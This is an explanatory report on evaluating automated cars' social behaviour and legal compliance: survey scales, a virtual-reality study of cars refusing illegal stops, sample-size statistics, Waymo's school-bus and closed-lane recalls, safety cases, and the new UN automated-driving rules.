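When two cars reach an uncontrolled junction together in New York, the driver on the left must yield. In the interviews, only four of the 50 participants mentioned this rule when asked how they decide who goes first, while 46 mentioned who arrived first. An automated car that relied on the rule could act legally and still surprise most of them.

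Unlike the merging study, this one had no human drivers as a baseline, so it can't show whether the responsive car was as pleasant to encounter as one driven by a person. The results also rest entirely on what participants reported. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) examines the recorded movements of both cars.

### A scale for considerate driving

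Results are hard to compare when researchers each write their own questions. *SPAT* (Şahin Ippoliti, Colley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a standard questionnaire about how considerate or aggressive another road user seems in a particular situation. Each item is a seven-point scale between two opposites, such as "courteous" and "impolite".

The researchers asked 318 people in the United States to rate four illustrated encounters. In two, a driver or a pedestrian gave way to the respondent. In the other two, a driver took the respondent's right of way at a crossing, or a pedestrian tried to annoy them. They used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer similarly, to reduce 32 items to 12. Four concern socialness (such as being helpful), six awareness of others, and two predictability.

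The driver who gave way scored 6.7 out of 7 for socialness but only 3.7 for predictability. The overall average of 6.1 hides this difference, so a test should report the three scores separately. The three-part structure fitted the answers about considerate behaviour well but those about aggressive behaviour less well. Respondents had also read a definition of prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others), which may have made the intended answers easier to guess.

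The researchers then tried the scale on a test track. Twenty-four people drove their own cars towards a gap between parked vehicles while a car with a hidden driver approached from the other side. A display on the front of that car either stayed off or signalled that the car was slowing down or accelerating. Each participant rated nine encounters.

| Display | Participant went first | Socialness | Predictability |
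|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 32 of 72 encounters | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Slowing down | 64 of 72 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Accelerating | 19 of 72 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Both signals significantly raised predictability, but only the slowing signal significantly raised socialness. The hidden driver also slowed or accelerated to match the display, so the results do not show how much the display itself contributed.

The scale has no pass mark, so to judge whether 4.8 is good enough, an engineer could ask people to rate human drivers at the same narrow gap. So far, Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues consider the scale suitable mainly for English speakers in the United States, and they recommend revalidating it for other languages and regions.

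### When the car insists on the law

Passengers may object to an automated car because it obeys the law. In *Law and Order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024) first showed 49 people in Germany videos of such cars. In one, the car drove past a friend waiting in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on. Thirty-seven participants said they would have behaved differently, but only 17 wanted the car to. Similar gaps appeared for speeding (32 and 10) and following distance (35 and 12). Asking participants what they would do can therefore produce quite a different standard from asking what the car should do.

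At Ulm University, the researchers then had 30 people aged 18 to 34 pick someone up from a no-stopping zone in virtual reality. The legal alternative was to drive on to a nearby car park and wait about a minute. Participants did this under five arrangements, twice each, and rated their conflict with the vehicle from 1 to 5:

| Arrangement | Conflict | Illegal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Participant drives | 1.80 | 52 of 60 |
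| Participant drives, car warns about the no-stopping zone | 3.24 | 47 of 60 |
| Automated car offers to hand over control | 3.15 | 41 of 60 |
| Automated car asks the participant to confirm the request | 3.32 | 46 of 60 |
| Automated car refuses and drives to the car park | 3.29 | 0 of 60 |

A warning raised the conflict score just as much when the participant was driving manually (second row). Without that row, the increase would look like an effect of automation. Stampf and colleagues suspect that participants heard the warning as a judgement on their behaviour. How the automated car handled an illegal request made no measurable difference to conflict.

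A car can get a high conflict score without being at fault. The questionnaire asks whether the person and the system aim for different outcomes, and they always do when a car refuses an illegal request. Participants reported more trust in the car that refused (3.87 out of 5) than in the car they drove themselves without warnings (3.44). A pass mark based on conflict alone could push a manufacturer towards allowing illegal stops.

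The virtual pick-up always succeeded in the end, and nobody had to pay the fine of €20 or €35. The study also left out people outside the car, such as a cyclist who has to swerve around it.

### What 24 out of 30 can prove

Suppose 30 people experience an automated car's merge and 24 of them call it considerate. That is 80%, but another 30 people might have given a different result. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a share, gives this 95% interval:

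[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.8), n is the number of people (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 63% to 90%. If the participants are a random sample of local drivers, the share of all local drivers who would approve could plausibly be anywhere in this range.

Suppose that at least 75% of drivers must approve. The observed 80% is above this pass mark, but the interval extends well below it, so the test has shown neither that the car meets the requirement nor that it fails. For the car to pass with 95% confidence, the whole interval should lie above 75%, which would take 28 approvals from 30 participants.

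More participants narrow the interval:

| Participants | Approvals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 300 | 240 | 75–84% |

A test needs about 300 participants to give a car with a true approval rate of 80% a roughly even chance of clearing a 75% pass mark. It is much easier to show that a car is far above the mark than slightly above it.

Asking the same 30 people ten times each does not produce 300 independent opinions, because someone who dislikes one merge will probably dislike the next. If r is the correlation between one person's ratings and m is the number of ratings per person, the equivalent number of independent ratings is:

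n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 30 people, ten ratings each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives only about 55.

Setting requirements for separate groups calls for even larger samples. If eight of ten pedestrians approve, the confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the result does not establish that most pedestrians approve. The pass mark should therefore specify the number of participants in each group and what happens when the result is inconclusive. Testing more people is a sensible default, provided the engineers decide in advance how many and adjust for the additional analysis. If they keep testing until the car passes, a poor car may eventually pass by chance.

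### Making the results more reliable

Watching people respond to the car itself avoids guessing their reactions from a model or from ratings of recorded drives. But participants are usually few, and often young. Before recruiting for *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), the researchers calculated that 26 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They recruited 40 to allow for dropouts, and 34 finished. The Ulm researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, so their study could easily have missed smaller ones.

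A larger sample of students would still leave out most road users. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of cars with external displays, acknowledges that its mostly young participants may not represent children or older people. Setting a minimum number of participants from each important group helps. Some groups need their own studies because a general sample of 30 might not include any of their members. One example is the deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026).

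People may be careless when danger is simulated. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) used an incentive to make participants take crashes seriously. In a study like the one in Ulm, researchers could deduct a small fine from participants' payment for each illegal stop. They can also compare many versions of a car in a simulator, then check the best one on a track with real vehicles at safe speeds.

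Some participants become more careful because someone is watching. In TRL's simulator, drivers could overtake a slow vehicle by pulling into a gap between two passing cars. They did so in only 45 of 360 drives, too few for a reliable comparison, and four of the 60 drivers accounted for nearly half of those overtakes. TRL suspected that it had recruited too many patient and cautious people. Researchers can screen for driving style, hide the exact purpose of a study until it is over, and compare participants' gaps and braking with recordings of local traffic. If participants leave much longer gaps than other drivers do, their tolerance of the automated car may be unusual too.

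*Are eHMIs always helpful?* points out that repetition can also make virtual traffic predictable. It helps to vary the encounters and to analyse each person's first encounter separately, since people on a real road usually get only one chance to interpret a particular car.

Habits are harder to deal with because they change after the study ends. TRL's participants had learned about automated cars from an information sheet, and a few said they would pull out in front of one if they were in a hurry. People who meet such cars every day may do this more often, or may stop noticing the cars. Researchers can invite the same participants back over several months, or compare them with people from a city where automated taxis are common.

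Comparisons between cities need care, because cities also differ in ways other than the one being studied. In the virtual-reality study *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026), replacing human-driven vehicles with automated ones made a significant difference to how cautiously pedestrians crossed in Newcastle but not in Toronto. A manufacturer that wants to use results from one city in another should therefore repeat at least part of the study there.

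## How to monitor compliance after release

A participant in a simulator study may meet an automated car 40 times. A robotaxi fleet meets thousands of people every day, in situations that no researcher chose. In-service monitoring, which United Nations rules also require of manufacturers, turns those encounters into evidence in six steps:

1. Define the encounter to count and what counts as a violation.
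2. Find these encounters in the fleet's recordings.
3. Add complaints, police reports and video from outside the fleet.
4. Divide the number of violations by the number of encounters.
5. Restrict or change the service when violations reach a level set in advance.
6. After a fix, measure again.

In one well-documented example, driverless taxis from the American company Waymo repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its flashing red lights and stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. The rule protects children who may cross the road in front of the bus.

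### Defining the encounter

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the American road safety agency to Waymo, contains a usable definition of a school bus violation. It covers passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is loading or unloading them, or is finishing, and passing one whenever its stop arm is out.

This wording includes cars that stop and then leave too early. The Austin school district's transport director complained that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A monitor that checked only whether the car had stopped would have missed many of these violations.

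Engineers need to define encounters just as carefully. Suppose a fleet commits five violations in 5,000 encounters with buses that are loading or unloading, a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the engineers also count 45,000 encounters with parked buses, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, although the cars drive no better.

NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company had learned of each incident. Waymo's recall report does not include the number of encounters. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a violation rate.

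### How the violations came to light

NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, the car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA judged that earlier incidents of this kind were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

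The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to check video from its own buses. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin, in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The video showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. The district could find these violations because all 519 of its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles.

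Waymo also found the problem through its own monitoring. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo identified a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on too early. The report does not give the location, so this may or may not be the Atlanta incident. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent.

### The recall and the incidents after it

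| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release dated 20 August |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another Austin school bus |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
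| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes an Austin bus after wrong advice from a remote worker |
| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo had already updated the cars over the previous weeks, so the recall did not bring them into a workshop. The school district had asked Waymo to suspend its service at school times, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo said it believed the fix was sufficient and declined, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

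By mid-January, Austin had counted 24 violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations, was also examining them. It later added the 25 March case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

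### What is known about the causes

Waymo says one cause involved a feature that stops its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software in some cars that were waiting for a school bus treated them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so they drove on. The fix was meant to make staying stopped for the bus take priority over getting out of the way.

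This is the manufacturer's own account, and it may not cover every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to this cause, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven are not among the 12. Those violations may have had other causes, or Waymo may not have received or classified a citation for them. Waymo said the car in the Atlanta case could not see the bus's lights or stop sign (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*).

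The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the 12 January incident from video. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three of them before the car sent the prompt, and there was no crash.

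The worker gave the wrong answer before the violation, but the NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why, or whether the software should have relied on that answer. The safety researcher Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). A scenario test of the car alone could have recorded a pass as soon as the car stopped. Monitoring therefore has to cover the whole service, including the people who advise the cars.

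These documents don't show whether Waymo tested its software on scenarios with stopped school buses before release. It may have had no such scenarios, or many that never triggered the faulty prediction. The recall report says that the fix passed validation before Waymo deployed it, but doesn't describe the tests.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a fleet has met n stopped buses without a violation, and the true probability of a violation in each encounter is p. If the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

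(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean encounters, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the fleet needs about 3,000 clean encounters.

Violations raise the number:

| Violations | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
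|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week could record 3,000 encounters in three weeks. A test team cannot replace these by running one scripted scenario 3,000 times. If the software and scenario stay the same, the first run largely determines the results of the rest, so the team learns about only one situation. Running 30 different scenarios 100 times each gives the team closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and those 30 are not a random sample of traffic because someone chose them.

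In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Suppose the cars had approached the buses 100 times without a fault. Even if the approaches were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 3%, or 30 times the target of 1 in 1,000. But they would not have been fully independent, because they shared the same car park, daylight and weather. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations on the road after the session. The session may not have been meant as proof, since Waymo described its work with the district as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

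Real encounters can also depend on each other. If seven cars drive into the same closed lane on one night, each endangers people, but the seven events are closer to one observation than to seven when estimating a rate.

### Checking whether the fix worked

Engineers can use the same rule to work out how long to wait after a fix. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate has fallen at all, they need a violation-free period long enough to have produced three violations at the old rate. To show a tenfold improvement, the period must be long enough to have produced 30.

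Austin's 19 violations in about 12 weeks amount to roughly 1.5 a week. At that rate, two school weeks without a violation would have been enough to show some improvement, if traffic stayed the same. Instead, the district's count rose by five between mid-November and mid-January. That period had about six school weeks after allowing for holidays, so the old rate would have produced about nine violations. When the average is nine, a count of five or fewer occurs by chance more than one time in ten. The published Austin figures are therefore consistent with a partial improvement or none, but they rule out a complete fix.

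NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix also does not show whether the incident rate rose or fell. Suppose a fleet had 20 incidents in the two months before a fix and 30 in the eight school months after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 4. If the fleet also grew, the rate per encounter would have fallen further.

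Austin's own figures up to January show 19 violations before the fix and five after it, the opposite trend from NHTSA's figures. NHTSA must have left out some of Austin's violations, or counted many later incidents, incidents from elsewhere or reports from Waymo itself. Bot Mutiny notes that the agency's summary lists only eight citations from the district. Waymo's record since March is also hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

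Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the number of encounters with stopped school buses as well as the number of citations. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses since August 2025, of which 19, or about 0.3%, went to Waymo, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's cars did better than other drivers if they accounted for more than about 0.3% of all encounters, and worse if they accounted for less.

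### Setting a trigger for action

A company should decide before release what violations would make it suspend driving, because once violations have occurred it can always find a reason to continue. When it chooses this trigger, it should know how often the trigger will cause false alarms.

Suppose the tolerated rate is 1 in 10,000 encounters and the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week. In four weeks, a car that just meets the standard commits 0.4 violations on average. A car that is ten times worse commits four. The table compares two triggers:

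| Trigger in a four-week period | Chance of a false alarm at the tolerated rate | Chance of detecting a tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 violations | 6% | 91% |
| 3 violations | 1% | 76% |

For school buses, a threshold of two violations seems the better choice, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a missed problem leaves children at risk. A single violation can be enough to trigger an investigation if it could be fatal, for instance if a car passes a bus while a child is crossing.

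The company also has to decide what to do when the trigger is met. It could take the affected cars off the road, close certain roads to them, or suspend the service at certain hours. In the school bus case, Waymo changed the software and kept its cars running. When its cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, it restricted where they could drive.

### Construction zones, closed lanes and police signals

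According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the freeway incidents began in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving in the city.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended all freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If it prioritised other hazards, it put a reasonable goal ahead of a more important one, as it did with the school buses.

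The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The software update began on 16 June, according to the recall register entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In another case, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing the traffic behind them (a rolling roadblock) and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

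California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo ended freeway trips nationwide. In November, Waymo announced a recall of 4,488 vehicles over the 11 closed-lane incidents, from which it reported no collisions or injuries. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall of the same size covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to do so.

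As with the school buses, more incidents of a similar kind occurred after a software fix. The dates alone do not show whether the later incidents had the same cause as those in spring.

Engineers could script a large part of these situations:

| Rule | What a script can include | What depends on reading a person |
|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped for a school bus | Lights, stop arm, children and the direction of approach | Whether the bus driver is waiting for the car to move |
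| Keep out of closed ramps and lanes | Signs, cones and work vehicles | Little, unless a worker is directing traffic |
| Stay behind a rolling roadblock | Police cars that slow down side by side | Recognising that the officers are holding traffic back on purpose |
| Obey police hand signals | An actor who gives standard signals | Whether an improvised signal is meant for this car, and when it ends |

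Closed lanes suit scenario tests best, since cones and signs do not respond to the car. The difficulty is covering enough layouts, including ones where a lorry has knocked cones over. Hand signals suit these tests least. An officer may wave one lane through while holding another, look at a driver to get their attention, or turn away for a moment without meaning that anyone may go. An actor can stage some of this, but real officers would have to judge whether the car understood them.

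The fault that Waymo described with the school-bus rule came from predicting what another vehicle was about to do. Although the rule looks easy to script, a test with a stationary bus might never have triggered the fault. The engineers could have added buses that edge forward or traffic that builds up behind the car if they had suspected that these would matter.

### What monitoring can miss

A fleet's own logs leave out any school bus that a car failed to recognise, so they can understate the number of violations.

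Engineers can estimate how many violations they have missed by comparing two sources, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the fleet's logs contain 40 violations in a city, cameras on the buses recorded 20, and 10 appear in both. The cameras thus confirm that the logs caught half of the violations that the cameras saw. If the logs also caught half of all violations, the total is:

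40 × 20 / 10 = 80

The two sources together contain only 50 different violations, so about 30 remain unseen. The estimate assumes that the sources miss violations independently. If low sun blinds the car and the bus camera at the same time, the true number is higher.

People can also check the monitor by watching a random sample of recordings in which it found no violations. If they find none in 3,000 recordings, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such recordings contain a violation that the monitor missed. The reviewers need the raw video, because a display of the software's detections would leave out any bus that the car had failed to detect.

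Failures of courtesy are harder to find because they usually leave no crash, citation or complaint, and SWOV doubts that monitoring can detect them. Fleet data can supply clues, such as how often people start to cross and then retreat, or how often drivers behind honk. These rates need to be compared with those for human-driven cars, since people retreat from those too. Engineers can then show a random sample of the encounters to assessors, or ask pedestrians at a busy crossing about the car that just passed.

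Monitoring also provides evidence only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Waymo finished the software update eight weeks after the first school-bus event that it linked to the fault. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

Releasing new software to a few cars first limits how many road users a fault can affect, but the company also collects evidence more slowly. If the full fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week, 5% of the fleet meets 50 and needs 60 weeks to reach 3,000 encounters. A small first release can catch a fault that appears in one encounter out of 20, but it will probably miss one that appears in one out of 1,000 unless the company keeps the release small for more than a year.

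### Traffic notices for driverless cars

Austin's cameras could produce citations because a city ordinance lets the school district mail them to a vehicle's registered owner. An ordinary traffic stop is more awkward because nobody is in the driver's seat to receive a ticket. California addressed this with Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

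Through the notices, the authority can learn of incidents that the car's own monitor did not detect. Engineers can also use each notice to check the monitor. If an officer saw a car fail to follow a hand signal and the log for that moment contains no violation, the monitor missed the offence.

Like Austin's citations, the notices are a weak measure of how often the cars break the law, because they come without a count of encounters. They also depend on where officers are and what they choose to pursue. The number of notices may rise because the cars drive worse, because there are more cars, or because more officers have learned that the notice exists. An officer can only report an apparent breach of the law, so a car that intimidates pedestrians without breaking a rule will not receive a notice.

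## How to combine the evidence for approval

An approval authority assessing an automated car may receive thousands of simulation results, a few dozen track tests, counts from a rule monitor, a study with 100 pedestrians and a plan for monitoring after release. These measure different things, so no formula combines them into a single score. Manufacturers instead present a safety case, which has to justify putting the vehicle on sale.

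### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for anyone already on a crossing". Evidence is a record that someone can inspect, such as the results of 400 simulated runs. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would have to include why the 400 runs represent the crossings in the ODD, why the simulated brakes behave like real ones, and why the results still apply to the software version on sale.

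If someone later finds that the simulated brakes were too strong on wet roads, a written argument makes it easy to see which claims are no longer supported.

Engineers split a broad claim into sub-claims narrow enough to test. They also have to argue that the broad claim follows from the sub-claims. If the ODD includes rain but every sub-claim concerns dry roads, the case has a gap, however good the tests are.

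### A safety case for a pedestrian crossing

Take the claim "the vehicle gives way properly at pedestrian crossings", for German town streets with a 50 km/h limit in daylight and rain. The case first has to define "properly". Suppose it means that the car obeys section 26 of the StVO, that pedestrians can tell it is yielding, and that it does not stop without a reason. One way to divide the claim is:

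| Sub-claim | Main method | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The definition of "properly" fits the law and the people affected | Legal analysis and a survey of pedestrians, passengers and drivers | The groups disagree, and a court may read the law differently |
| 2. The car detects people at the crossing in time | Recorded sensor data and track tests with dummies | Some people look unlike anyone in the recordings |
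| 3. It stops for anyone who is on the crossing or committed to crossing | Scripted scenarios in simulation, with a sample repeated on a track | The software may fail an easy case after passing a harder one |
| 4. It yields when someone recognisably wants to cross | Rule monitor, with lawyers reviewing disputed cases | The formula may miss an intention that a person would recognise |
| 5. It does not get into a stand-off with a hesitant pedestrian | Responsive simulated pedestrians | Real people may hesitate differently |
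| 6. Pedestrians can tell that it is yielding | Study with human participants | Participants know that the car cannot hurt them |
| 7. It does not stop needlessly | Test drives on public roads | A few drives contain few encounters of each kind |
| 8. It still does all this after release and after updates | Regression tests and in-service monitoring | Pedestrians who step back rarely complain |

For example, suppose the standard for sub-claim 6 requires at least 60% of pedestrians to recognise that the car is yielding, and 75 out of 100 do so in a simulator. The 95% Wilson interval is 66–82%, so the result passes because the whole interval is above 60%.

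But the participants saw a virtual car, so the engineers repeat the study on a track with 20 people. Thirteen recognise that the car is yielding, which gives a confidence interval of 43% to 82%. The track result is compatible with the simulator result but far too imprecise to confirm it. An honest case would claim only that people understood the car in the simulator, and would record as an open doubt whether they would understand it on real streets. The manufacturer could then commit to interviewing pedestrians at several busy crossings in the first month after release.

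Engineers can combine some of the other doubts mathematically. Sub-claims 2, 3 and 4 each concern a failure that could endanger a pedestrian. If p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of these failures in one encounter, then:

probability of any of the three ≤ p₂ + p₃ + p₄

If the upper bounds on three failure rates are 2, 1 and 5 in a million, the total failure rate is at most 8 in a million. This is true even if the failures tend to occur together, so the engineers don't have to assume independence. However, if each bound holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. To guarantee 95% overall, the engineers need about 98.3% for each, which raises the number of failure-free encounters needed to support a bound of p from about 3/p to about 4.1/p.

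Sub-claim 6 does not belong in this sum. A very low collision rate cannot make up for leaving pedestrians unsure whether the car will stop, because the main claim requires the car both to avoid collisions and to make its intentions clear.

Two pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. If the rule monitor and the road drives both use the car's own log, neither will show pedestrians the car failed to detect. Cameras at a few crossings would be a more independent check.

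### UN Regulation No. 185 and the Global Technical Regulation

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum that maintains UN vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving that rely on safety cases. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement. Twelve parties to that agreement, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for the GTR, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in a database of vehicle regulations.

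The vote did not put either text into force on the road. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement must now decide how much of the GTR to take into national law, and must notify the forum if it cannot do so. Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The six-month period for objections began with a treaty notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted a wait of only about a month after the vote.

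The UN regulation on automated driving applies to systems at Level 3 and above. Such a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users. Within its ODD, it must follow traffic rules, avoid collisions and respond properly in normal, critical and failure situations (Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*). It must also avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably.

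Even the definition of "other road user" is unsettled. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The working group postponed the question, although an annex to the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

Manufacturers have four main duties:

- They run a safety management system, which covers how the company identifies risks, trains staff and handles safety problems over the whole life of the product. Auditors check it.
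- They test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible.
- They write a safety case.
- They monitor the cars after release and report critical and significant occurrences. The cars must carry a data recorder.

The authority then runs confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, the assessor would derive these from the system's description and the claims in the safety case, and could choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. Another proposal would require an analysis of the cause of any collision involving the car during testing. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem.

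The rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted them (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This leaves the manufacturer to propose what "properly" means for the crossing and how to show it.

### The draft guidance

A separate guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules in the same way, without adding obligations. The UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed it in September 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

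GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to determine what a competent and careful driver would do, but they should explain their method and take account of national differences. They may combine several approaches, none of which is presumed to be better. A British proposal names two kinds of approach, comparing the car with a reference driver and specifying the behaviour expected of the car. A simulated reference driver is a sensible choice for sub-claim 3 but would be a poor one for sub-claim 6, because a braking model cannot show whether a pedestrian understood the car.

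Joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic may all require other people to adjust their speed. Another British proposal would treat these as normal interaction, which the ban on unreasonable disruption permits (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)).

Without this clarification, a literal reading could make an automated car wait forever in a side road. But the proposal doesn't limit how hard the next driver may have to brake, so the manufacturer still has to justify a threshold between gentle braking, which is clearly acceptable, and an emergency stop, which is not.

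The guidance also covers police and other road-safety agents. Their instructions include pulling over, giving way, avoiding a road and not overtaking, and they may use lights, sirens, loudspeakers or written signs. The system needs a strategy for detecting and following these instructions. A car may hand control to a user who is ready to take over. For other cars, manufacturers may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case that relies on remote staff should therefore include evidence of how quickly and accurately they respond.

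European Commission proposals for the guidance address two other weak points, the choice of participants in human tests and the coverage of scenario tests. Participants who represent users should not all be engineers, and manufacturers should explain how they calculated the number of participants. To show coverage, manufacturers can consider the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, although according to a footnote none of these is enough on its own.

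### Matching requirements to evidence

Many of these ideas come from earlier UN work on a "New Assessment/Test Method" (NATM). NATM has five pillars: simulation, track tests, real-world tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and in-service monitoring. It describes the kinds of assessment an authority needs but does not supply the tools for them.

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper from TNO, fill part of this gap. They derive test scenarios from the ODD and the requirements, search several scenario databases through one interface, and distribute the scenarios among simulation, track and road. They also distinguish three types of requirement, which need different evidence:

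| Requirement | Example at the crossing | Evidence in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The car stops before the markings | A table of all tests with their results, and an explanation of how the engineers chose them |
| General | It causes no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | An argument about which collisions are foreseeable and preventable, supported by statistics |
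| Soft | It does not confuse pedestrians | A description of how the car responds and how the manufacturer evaluated this, which the authority can spot-check |

The examples are adapted to the crossing; the paper takes its own from UN Regulation No. 157.

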